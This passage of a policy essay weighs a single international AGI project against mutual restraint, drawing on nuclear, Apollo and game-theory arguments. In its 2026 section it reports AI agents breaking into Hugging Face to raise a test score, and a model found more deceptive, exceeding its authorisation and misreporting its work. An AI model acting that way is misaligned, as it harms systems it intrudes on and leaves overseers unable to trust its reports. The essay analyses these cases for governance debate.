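| MAGIC | Any state that signs; fewer may take part in the most advanced research | Member states, with no voting rules set out | Ban on training above a compute limit; tracking of chips; export controls | Shared fairly among members, beginning with scientific results |
| Pooled civilian project | The United States, allies and companies first; ideally every country | Public and government input on rules and risks; wider approval for the biggest decisions | A large lead in compute and talent, perhaps with a ban later | Access for everyone, often to weaker versions of the models |
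| Inspection agency with one training facility | Countries that accept checks on their compute | Agency supervises the release of models | Limits on chip imports for countries that refuse checks | Models shared out from the facility |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders; other countries and large companies can buy shares | United States holds 52% of votes; major decisions need two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders | Compute limit; loss of all AI trade for countries that break the rules | Profits in proportion to investment; 10% of shares for all countries that comply |

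### Time to be careful

The main argument for a monopoly is that it would give the developer time to fix safety problems. When several developers are closely matched, one that stops for three months to fix a safety problem may fall behind another that carries on. Hausenloy and colleagues add that a safer design is likely to be less capable at first, so competition favours the more dangerous one. A developer with no close rival could stop when a test went badly and resume once it understood the cause. Brundage also points out that today the best security engineer and the best safety researcher can each help only one project, which may not be the one with the most powerful model.

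Forethought thinks that once AI systems can do AI research, being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. During a pause, the developer could set large numbers of these systems to work on safety before making them more capable.

This is a strong argument, but the extra time comes from the developer's lead over everyone else, and a legal monopoly helps only as far as it creates that lead. If China stayed outside and was six months behind, a project could pause for less than six months before losing its lead. Brundage accepts that the number and skill of outsiders limit how long the project could slow down.

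To get far ahead, the project may also have to speed up AI development first. Forethought wants it to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, and expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. It would accept an earlier arrival of AGI in return for the ability to stop and start development. This is a gamble because the project would certainly speed up development, but its leaders might not choose to pause it.

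Forethought has become less confident, for two reasons given in a footnote to *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the same design. AI may speed up its own development less than the author had thought, and ordinary commercial pressure may be enough to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. If either is true, a monopoly would bring the world less benefit but be just as dangerous.

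A monopoly could even slow safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many independent groups would probably make faster progress than one secret facility. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction, might be a compromise.

### Who would control it

Whoever controlled the only advanced AI developer would have enormous power. Forethought's top priority is a project that is politically feasible, gives the developer at least a temporary monopoly and keeps any one country from controlling superintelligence. Its proposal still gives the United States most of the votes, because Forethought doubts the United States would join on any other terms.

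The requirement that two-thirds of votes support a major decision protects the other founders less than it seems to, because the United States could reach that threshold alone. It holds 52% of the shares, the other founders hold 15%, 10% is reserved for countries that comply, and 23% is for sale. Companies can buy shares but cannot vote, so if they bought the full 23%, the United States would hold 67.5% of the shares that could carry votes. The only remaining limit would be the second requirement, that two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, agree. The Five Eyes therefore could not decide alone, and any four founders could block a decision.

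Voting rules are of little use if the host country ignores them. Half of the project's compute would be in the United States, so Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches that could shut down the data centres. It also proposes encrypting the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run a copy. Each founder would hold a part, and two-thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to unlock the weights. Forethought admits that the United States might not tolerate the kill switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

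These measures resemble the "strategic balance" of 1946, but they would have to work much faster. Baruch thought that a country that seized a nuclear plant might need a year to make a bomb, which would give others time to react. A country that seized a data centre already running an advanced model could use the model the same day. Encryption protects stored copies of a model better than running ones, because chips normally have to decrypt a model to run it. Brundage notes that the parts of today's chips that can keep a model hidden while it runs are too small for the largest models.

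Brundage replies more broadly that the world can concentrate AI in one place and still spread the power to make decisions about it, as CERN does with particle accelerators and governments do with electricity companies. Brundage would give some decisions to people chosen at random, who would have no national or company interest to defend. The CERN and electricity precedents are not very reassuring, because no country would gain much by seizing an accelerator, and an electricity company has a government above it that can enforce the rules. A world AI developer would have only the governments that shared it to enforce its rules.

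### Keeping the models from being stolen

Combining the leading projects would give thieves one very valuable target, but it would also let the best security staff defend one place instead of many. Hausenloy and colleagues want computers with no internet connection, strict background checks, and separate teams that know little of each other's work. Under their proposal, staff who leaked secrets could go to prison. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that such secrecy is possible. It is a bad example because, although the project stayed hidden from most of the public, Soviet spies at Los Alamos passed on the design of the bomb.

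Brundage would not pool advances in AI capability until security was much better, because the pooled knowledge would probably be stolen. He argues that today's AI data centres are either large and insecure or small and secure. The project would need large, secure ones with chips that were hard to tamper with, and friendly experts would regularly test their security by trying to break in. It might also divide its research secrets among teams so that one spy could not take them all.

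As more countries take part, more people gain access to something worth stealing. MAGIC would let every member join the ban and share the benefits, but admit fewer to the most advanced research. Many members would then have to trust a laboratory whose work they could not see, much as Britain had to trust the United States in 1946. Brundage proposes keeping the model weights secret but being open about most other things, including who can change a model's behaviour.

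### Enforcing the ban

Compute is something like uranium for AI, because training a frontier model requires a great many advanced chips. Hausenloy and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could obtain enough of them. They propose that governments first order cloud companies to refuse training runs above the compute limit. These companies already track the size of their customers' jobs.

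But the rule of 1946 does not transfer well to AI. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, a uranium mine that did not belong to the authority would have been a violation in itself. Under MAGIC, a large data centre would remain legal, and only some uses of it would be illegal. Inspectors would again have to tell lawful use from unlawful use, which Barnard and colleagues thought inspection could not do. The international developer could avoid this problem by owning every large collection of advanced chips, but it would then also control much of the world's ordinary computing.

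The limit would also need constant revision. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time, though each reduction would restrict more harmless work. In practice, the proposed limits have risen. Forethought's 2026 limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's 2023 limit because the models already in general use have grown. Brundage thinks that more compute will always be an advantage, so a project with far more of it than anyone else should stay ahead even if good algorithms leak. But he accepts that if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to design a new biological weapon, an outsider who reached that level would be dangerous however far ahead the project was.

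Brundage is more optimistic than the history of the Baruch Plan might suggest. AI began in private companies, not in a military programme, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few firms, such as ASML, that nobody can yet replace. North Korea, by contrast, built nuclear weapons on a small budget. Zaidi and Dafoe still think the nuclear supply chain is easier to control, because controlling it disrupts few other industries. These views are compatible. Governments could restrict the supply of the best chips because only a few companies make them, but the restriction would be expensive because so many businesses use them.

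Political resistance could be harder to overcome than any of this. ControlAI, a campaign group, concludes from the Baruch Plan in *Cold War to Code War* that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be best for humanity. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. A state that refused to join would still have to face some penalty. Forethought proposes cutting it off from all AI trade. This might persuade a small country but would be a much weaker threat against China, because China has its own chips and models.

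### Ending the monopoly

MAGIC has no end date. Its developer would decide when a model was safe enough to share, even though that decision would affect the developer's own power. Brundage asks how to wind the project down gracefully if it became a failing bureaucracy, but does not answer the question.

Forethought would make its treaty temporary, as Intelsat's founders did. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, and a committee of experts could decide whether AGI had arrived. But the draft has no provision for failed negotiations. The temporary rules would presumably continue, which would suit the United States as the largest shareholder. Since changing the treaty is a major decision, any four founders could also block a reform that everyone else wanted.

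A treaty could instead end the monopoly on a set date unless a large majority of members voted to renew it. That would make it harder for one country to keep control indefinitely, but as the date approached, members that expected the monopoly to end would have good reason to prepare in secret for the race that would follow.

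## The case for restraint instead of a joint project

Supporters of a single international developer want to ban everyone else from building the most advanced AI so that one joint body can build it carefully. Others want the ban without the joint body. They want governments to agree first on what nobody will build and how to verify compliance, and they doubt that the record of CERN or Intelsat offers much evidence of whether governments can do this.

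### Building together and holding back together

The economist Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) helps to explain this doubt. It is about global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped to provide them. Barrett sorts these goods by the effort they need. As Anomaly (2009) explains in a review of the book, some need only a single best effort. For example, one capable country could make everyone safer by building a system to deflect an asteroid. Slowing climate change takes the combined efforts of many countries, although one as small as Monaco makes little difference. Eradicating polio takes an effort from every country. Barrett devotes a separate chapter to mutual restraint, or "agreeing what states ought not to do".

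Two examples with invented numbers show how building differs from restraint. In the first, two states want a research machine that costs 8 and would be worth 5 to each of them. Neither will build it alone, because it would lose 3. If each pays 4, each gains 1. They may argue over the split, since neither is worse off as long as it pays no more than 5. But once they have agreed, neither has a reason to back out, because a state that stopped paying would save 4 and lose a machine worth 5 to it. Its partner would also notice the missing payment at once and could stop work.

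Now suppose the same two states are racing to build a dangerous technology. The table shows what one state gets for each combination of their choices.

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 2 | −1 |
| It races | 3 | 0 |

Whatever the other state does, a state's payoff is 1 higher if it races than if it holds back. Both therefore race and get 0, although each would get 2 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett (1999) warns that when states play it only once, with no authority above them, they cannot sustain the outcome that is best for everyone.

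States usually deal with each other many times, so the threat of a future race can deter cheating. Suppose there are ten rounds, and a state that discovers cheating races from then on. Two honest states end with 20 each. A state that cheats and is caught after one round ends with 3, but one that hides its cheating for seven rounds ends with 21, more than it would have earned by staying honest. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, treats the ability to tell cooperation from cheating as one of the conditions that make reciprocity work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a country could sign a safety agreement and carry on through classified programmes or private companies. With AI, a hidden head start might decide the race permanently, leaving no later rounds in which to punish the cheat.

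For seventy years European governments have kept paying for CERN, which they all wanted and could not afford separately. None of them had to keep a promise that it could have profited from breaking in secret. Intelsat came closer to restraint, because its members agreed not to set up competing systems, but nobody can run a commercial satellite network in secret. *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on Barrett's later work, makes the same distinction between coordinating actions, which states find fairly easy, and enforcing voluntary promises, which they find much harder. A good record in joint science is therefore weak evidence that the same governments could hold each other to a limit on AI.

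### The argument that a joint laboratory would be unsafe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want a worldwide ban on developing advanced AI and oppose even a single international laboratory. A joint laboratory would have enough time only if everyone else's work were banned, so they consider what harm it could do under such a ban. They answer in an online supplement, *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, that nobody has the technical ability to make smarter-than-human AI safe. They argue that bringing the researchers together would not help, because "an international collaboration of alchemists can't transmute lead into gold" any more than one alchemist can.

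Yudkowsky and Soares also distrust the people who would run a joint project. For decades, the director would have to refuse thousands of proposals from optimistic scientists who promised a cure for cancer if the rules were a little looser. They expect most directors to think approving research is part of the job. They cite the Chernobyl disaster and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, both in 1986. By their account, the Chernobyl operators had failed to complete a safety test three times, and NASA had postponed the shuttle launch three times. Each went ahead on the fourth attempt because another delay would have been embarrassing.

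Yudkowsky and Soares admit they know less about institutions than about machine intelligence, and two disasters are too few to show how often organisations stop in time. NASA did stop flying crews after the Apollo fire, although the fire itself shows the harm that deadline pressure can do. The same worry applies to a ban, because governments would have to turn down the same promised cures for just as long while voters and companies asked them to relent.

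Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with alchemy assumes what they need to prove. Chemistry cannot turn lead into gold, but researchers disagree about whether more work could make advanced AI safe. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can make it safe now, their objection is mainly to a laboratory that builds ever more capable models. It applies much less to one that only studies existing models, as some versions of a CERN for AI would.

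If they are right about the danger, a state that built such an AI would die along with everyone else, so the payoff of 3 for racing alone would become an enormous loss. Each state would then hold back for its own sake and no longer be tempted to cheat. But governments act on what they believe, so they would hold back only if they believed in the danger. Hatz found that many writers on AI and nuclear history make a similar point, that governments broadly agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima but have no such agreement about AI.

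### An inspection agency first

Others want an inspection agency before any joint laboratory. Their usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which OpenAI's leaders cited in 2023. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Its inspectors take measurements, fix seals and cameras to equipment, and check whether any material has gone missing. The IAEA also sets safety standards and helps countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation. It cannot punish violations itself, but its board can report a country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

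Iraq and North Korea exposed different weaknesses in this system. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared, while Iraq worked on a bomb out of their sight. Other countries learned how far it had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then drew up stronger rules that let inspectors look for undeclared work, but each country decides whether to accept them. In North Korea, inspectors' samples indicated in 1992 that the country had made more plutonium than it admitted, but it still left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An agency for AI would need to find hidden data centres, and it would need governments willing to act on what it found.

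Some of the inspectors' work would be harder with AI than with nuclear weapons. Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. Once somebody has released a trained model's weights, controls on the chips that trained it come too late. Software also changes faster than international agencies usually do. Hatz reports a more hopeful study by Baker, which compares AI with nuclear arms control and concludes that inspectors could manage the problem if they concentrated on chips and if governments developed the methods in advance.

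Supporters of this approach often want governments to agree on "red lines", things no AI developer may do, and create the agency afterwards. With nuclear weapons, the agency came first. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before countries began signing the NPT. Hatz cites Boudreaux's explanation that the NPT did better than the Baruch Plan because by the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. If AI followed the same course, the United States and China would agree on limits only after both had built the AI systems they feared.

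Promises made without inspectors have a mixed record. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American research organisation CNA, describes the pause in nuclear testing that the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1958. Both countries rushed through many tests before it started. The pause then held for nearly three years, despite doubts about whether anyone could verify a permanent ban, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Their 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were harder to detect from abroad. A first agreement on AI might likewise have to cover only what outsiders can check, even if that leaves out more dangerous work.

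Others expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think how soon its effects arrive will depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations change. They therefore prioritise reforming institutions and building resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. A resilient hospital, for example, could keep working through a cyberattack.

A country can improve its resilience without a treaty, and doing so could make restraint easier. In the race, a state that holds back while the other races gets −1. If better defences raised that to 0.5, the state would no longer have to race just because its rival did. It would still be tempted to race if its rival held back, so resilience would remove only one of the two incentives to race. Resilience would also do little against an AI as dangerous as the one Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

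### Restraint with benefits attached

Restraint is easier to sustain when countries that cheat would lose a benefit, which is a reason to want some joint building after all. The NPT offered countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear technology if they promised not to acquire the bomb. Several proposals adapt this bargain for AI. Under "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals Hatz reviews, countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. "NPT+", another of them, would allow a limited spread of advanced AI, with rules on its use and a share of the benefits for other countries. Ho and colleagues suggest that an international safety project publish its safety findings for everyone and license its commercially valuable inventions cheaply to members.

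The race example shows how large such a benefit would have to be. In that example, a state gains 1 by racing instead of holding back. Suppose each state also receives a benefit worth 2, which it loses if inspectors catch it racing. If inspectors catch every cheat, the loss of 2 outweighs the gain and deters racing. If they catch only half, the average loss is 1, which just cancels the gain. If they catch a quarter, the benefit has to be worth more than 4. In general, the benefit multiplied by the chance of being caught must exceed the gain from cheating. Sharing benefits therefore makes up for some weakness in verification, but no benefit is large enough if cheats are never caught.

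It also matters whether suppliers can withdraw the benefit. They can refuse to send a country replacement or newer AI chips, and they can cut off its access to a model over the internet overnight. But they can't take back a copy of the model itself, or the knowledge that scientists bring home from a joint laboratory. Civilian nuclear help could also leave a country with something its supplier couldn't take back. India, which never joined the NPT, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

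Countries that never join are a separate problem. Barrett (1998) thinks international cooperation is limited mainly by the difficulty of deterring these free-riders, rather than of making members comply. Anomaly describes how the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, deterred them. Once enough countries had signed, members restricted trade with the rest, which made staying out expensive. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change set emissions limits for only 38 rich countries, and more than 150 others could benefit without doing anything.

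Anomaly adds that the Montreal Protocol's task was easier because the chemicals it banned had cheap substitutes, while clean energy was expensive. Frontier AI looks more like energy, since a company that wants the best model has no cheap substitute for it. Governments also value the technology for both defence and growth. Trade penalties like Montreal's might help enforce a limit on AI, but they would have to be much heavier.

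### The slowdown of 2026

In 2026 AI companies began to experiment with restraint under conditions much like those of the race. In June Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argued that pausing alone would only change which company led the field. Anthropic wanted several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others, according to Quartz (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July and signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, described the same pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research.

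Accidents made the subject more urgent. OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in had forced his company to pause model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). By early September, Anthropic had also paused some training (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

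On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable group of agents behaving like OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he thought an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

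Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours.

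They committed to much less than the plan contained. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, but nobody accepted a limit on speed. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the two companies to slow down without waiting for the government. Even a voluntary agreement carried legal risk, and an antitrust suit followed within a week. Amodei had also said in advance that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would overtake them.

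ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the agreements Amodei wants with China, beginning with the easiest. Governments might first ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is useful, although counting missiles is easier than measuring the speed of a company's research.

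On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the purpose was to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

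The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland (2026) notes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the company's other research would continue during the delay. The group expected a larger effect from another of Anthropic's experiments, in which the company waits 14 days before using a new model for research on more capable ones. It estimated that continuing these waits while AI was speeding up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

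These figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. They also measure only time. Anthropic could use the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, which would be worth doing even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon as they would have otherwise. But the figures suggest that a company can make a real sacrifice in a close race without slowing the field much.

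Amodei now wants the law to require more, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes compulsory risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, along with a speed limit. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay automated AI research by about two months and the broader white-collar milestone by three and a half to five months. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States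 would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

A law would also answer Karpf's objection to the September plan in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties, and that nobody should rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. Congress could give that backing to American evaluators but not to inspectors in China, where any penalty would depend on the Chinese government or on what other countries were willing to withhold.

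## Whether the goal is one that a large project can reach

After Apollo 11, many Americans concluded that a country that could put people on the Moon could do almost anything it chose. A *New York Times* columnist suggested that the same concentration of effort and control might bring similar success on "some useful earthly project". People who want an Apollo-style project for AI reason similarly. Logsdon examined this argument in January 1970, six months after the landing, and found that it held only in special circumstances.

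### Logsdon's four conditions

A government could repeat a decision like Kennedy's, Logsdon concluded, when four things were true:

- Leaders know, with a high degree of probability, that the objective is technically feasible when they commit to it.
- Political debate has gone on long enough to show who supports the objective, who opposes it and how strong each side is.
- A dramatic occasion, such as a crisis, forces a decision.
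- The leaders in office want to start large, long-term government projects and have the political skill to pick the right moment.

Kennedy could trust his advisers on feasibility because he had asked an engineering question. Specialists in government, universities and industry had studied how to reach the Moon for several years and had found no gap in knowledge that would prevent it. If Kennedy had asked about controlling people instead of things, Logsdon thought, he would have received a much vaguer answer and taken a much greater risk.

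The "Apollo approach" therefore fails when the aim requires people to change deep-seated behaviour. Logsdon's examples were ending racial prejudice and replacing the nation-state with another form of political organisation. A single international AI developer would leave the nation-state in place but require a change of the same kind, because governments would have to give up control over a technology they consider vital. Logsdon was more hopeful about social problems with a large technical component, where what the physicist Alvin Weinberg called a "technological fix" could buy time to deal with the underlying cause.

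Logsdon later became more pessimistic. In *John F. Kennedy's Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today*, a 2011 article for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that the Moon landing needed no major innovation and no change in human behaviour, and that very few other goals are like that. The American "War on Cancer", for example, needed both research breakthroughs and millions of people to stop smoking. He adds that no other large civilian programme had succeeded in forty years. This goes too far, since the Human Genome Project met its goals two years early. But that project fits his criteria quite well, because it relied mainly on making a known sequencing method faster and cheaper.

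The political conditions took time to develop. Americans had argued about space for more than three years before Kennedy's decision, and the question had already reached a president twice. Gagarin's flight ended the argument. Logsdon thought a crisis seldom produces a good new policy but often lets leaders adopt one that others have already worked out. He suspected that leaders could fairly easily create a crisis when they needed one, but doubted it would unite people as well as a real one. The possibility of a created crisis is a good reason to check the evidence when someone says a rival is about to win the AI race.

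### Why later space programmes failed

In *Success Factors in Human Space Programs* (2015), NASA engineer Harry Jones compares Apollo with four later American human spaceflight programmes. He concludes that large crash programmes start and continue only when urgent political necessity creates the will to pay for them, and that they succeed only if they are technically feasible with the resources provided.

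A president's announcement is not enough to make a large project succeed. In 1989, on the twentieth anniversary of Apollo 11, George H. W. Bush proposed a permanent Moon base and a mission to Mars. NASA estimated the cost at $500 billion over 20 to 30 years, and the plan was soon abandoned. His son, George W. Bush, announced similar aims in 2004. President Obama tried to cancel that programme in 2010, but Congress saved the rocket and the crew capsule. Neither Bush had a rival to beat, and nobody had shown how to protect a crew's health from radiation and weightlessness on the way to Mars.

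Jones lists eight factors as necessary, including a clear goal, support from the president and Congress, and a safety culture where lives are at risk. The five programmes Jones studies are too few to show that all eight are necessary. Affordability, one of the eight, also explains little, since Jones counts Apollo as affordable because the government paid for it.

The analysis is more useful in showing that Apollo went ahead without broad public support. It cites the historian Roger Launius, who found that most Americans in the 1960s did not think Apollo was worth the cost, except in one poll taken around the first landing. A government that felt threatened enough could probably start a crash programme for AI without such support too.

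That possibility makes Logsdon's worry about concentrated control more serious. He thought the Apollo approach required control that democracies rightly distrust, and he asked citizens to watch such programmes carefully. The danger was limited with Apollo because a Moon rocket gives the people in charge little power over anyone else, but advanced AI could give them a great deal. Jones also counts limited oversight as something that helped Apollo. NASA investigated the 1967 fire through a review board staffed largely by its own people, which kept information from outsiders. If a government AI programme had the same freedom, the public would have to rely on the developer's account of its own accidents.

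### How to tell that AGI is one project away

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, tried to work out how anyone would know that AGI had become feasible in this sense. They start from the "surface area" of a problem, meaning how easily many people can work on different parts of it at once. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew how to divide up the work. By 1942 scientists had identified separate problems, such as enriching uranium, and more money could bring faster progress. Levin and Maas call this stage the "runway" and propose six signs that AI has reached it:

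- Researchers have a list of smaller problems that would add up to AGI if they solved them all.
- They can estimate how much performance will improve with more compute, data or training time.
- Progress depends more on things money can buy, such as chips, than on rare insights.
- Researchers can try several approaches at once, so a single failure does not stop them.
- Experiments give quick results.
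- Companies and governments behave as if they know how to use far more money.

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AI had probably not reached the "runway", the point from which a large project could reach AGI. Nobody had published a full plan for AGI, and no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. GPT-3, the most striking model of the time, had cost an estimated $12 million to train. An effort on the scale of Apollo or the Manhattan Project would have cost about $80 billion a year, which they considered effectively beyond the means of private companies.

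That judgement is now out of date. Microsoft's infrastructure budget for 2025 alone was as large, although much of it serves customers rather than research. Levin and Maas also pointed out that doubling the number of researchers does not double the number of discoveries, but companies that use AI to speed up research can turn money into progress more directly. There is still no agreed list of the problems that remain, but models have improved so quickly without one that it may matter less than Levin and Maas expected.

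Levin and Maas also expected governments to start the race suddenly, once they believed that AGI was within reach and that their rivals might believe it too. But companies reached this scale of spending first, and the American government still has no crash programme for AGI. Levin and Maas recognised that a government could also start too early. From 1983 to 1993, DARPA (formerly ARPA) spent about $100 million a year on an early attempt at something like AGI, with a very primitive understanding of what it would involve.

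### Three goals for AI

Kennedy's goal was to land a man on the Moon and return him safely to Earth, and one flight could show whether NASA had done it. Success is harder to recognise in AI because a model can become more capable without becoming more reliable, and even a reliable model can serve a harmful purpose. Whether an AI project would pass Logsdon's test therefore depends on its goal.

| Condition | More capable AI | AI that reliably does what people intend | Agreed rules for its use |
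|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be feasible | Yes for further large gains; the date of AGI is less certain | Not yet; researchers disagree about whether present methods will be enough | Only in part; tools can help with checking, but governments and companies must also change their behaviour |
| Debated long enough | Yes; the main supporters and opponents are well known | Almost everyone supports the aim, but they disagree about methods and how long to wait | Partly; many proposals exist, but positions are still changing |
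| Dramatic occasion | None yet that has led to a government crash programme; a rival's breakthrough might | Yes for some companies, after the accidents of 2026 | The same accidents brought attention, but no binding limit on the pace of development |
| Willing and skilled leaders | Yes in the companies; governments have done much less | Some companies have delayed models; no government has made this an Apollo-sized project | Some company leaders ask for rules; governments have yet to agree on them |

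The evidence of feasibility is strongest for more capable AI. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first of the company's models to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's AI has also solved the Navier–Stokes problem. A government that paid for more capable AI could therefore be fairly confident of getting it. But companies are already building it with their own money, so the case for a public project would depend mainly on who would control the result or how carefully the developers would work.

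Reliability has not improved as steadily. In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told reporters that the model had improved in some ways, such as "model laziness". But it fell short on staying within what it was authorised to do and on telling users what work it had done, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on both.

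OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was short. This is encouraging because it suggests that developers can find and reduce such faults, though the release shows only that OpenAI considered the later model good enough. In 1961, before most of the work had begun, NASA's engineers could say that they needed no breakthrough, but nobody can yet say that with similar confidence about making much more capable AI reliable.

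The most dramatic argument for agreed rules came from events in the summer. OpenAI paused its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level as reasons for the company's concern. The closest comparison to the break-in is Gagarin's flight, which made Americans want to go faster because they saw that they were behind the Soviet Union. The break-in instead gave AI companies a reason to slow down, so it helped the case for safety work and rules more than the case for a race to AGI.

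Political attention grew in the autumn, with the chief executives' call for a slowdown and Trump's new task force. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But attention does not solve the problem of deep-seated behaviour, because no engineering project can make companies and governments keep rules they could gain by breaking.

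A project could still build some of the tools the rules would need, such as reliable ways to check how a data centre uses its chips. These would be a technological fix in Weinberg's sense. They could make an agreement less risky for both the United States and China, though they would not make either country want one. Such tools look more suitable for a project with a budget and a deadline than anything else in the table's last column.

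### Problems nobody foresaw

Supporters of a crash programme can reply that this test is too strict, because successful projects also ran into unforeseen problems. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos found that plutonium made in reactors would react too early in the gun-type bomb they had planned. They reorganised the laboratory around a much harder design, which used explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides, and tested it successfully about a year later. NASA chose its route to the Moon only after Kennedy set the goal, and it recovered from a fatal fire.

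Levin and Maas likewise expect any ambitious programme to run into obstacles, which is partly why their signs include parallel approaches and quick feedback. A well-funded safety programme could try several methods at once, as Groves did with his plants for making explosive material, without needing to know in advance which would work.

A project can begin before anyone has solved every problem, as this reply says, but only if engineers can tell when something goes wrong. Plutonium did not behave differently when scientists measured it, whereas an AI model that misreports its actions can make a failed test look like a success. The Milwaukee Sun reports that OpenAI's internal tests found more deception in GPT-6.1 Astra than in its predecessor, including cases in which the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. The tests were useful for catching those cases, but they could not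 show how many others they had missed.

The problem also changes as AI models improve, because a safety method that works on one model may fail on a more capable one, whereas the Moon was no harder to reach in 1969 than in 1961. After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA could stop flying crews for 20 months, redesign the spacecraft and try again. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, nobody would have that chance after losing control of a sufficiently advanced AI. Even a less extreme accident could be hard to undo if copies of the model had spread. Money and parallel work help most when people can detect failures and survive them, and a programme would need to show that it could do both before it relied on solving problems along the way.

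### What would show that safety is ready for an Apollo

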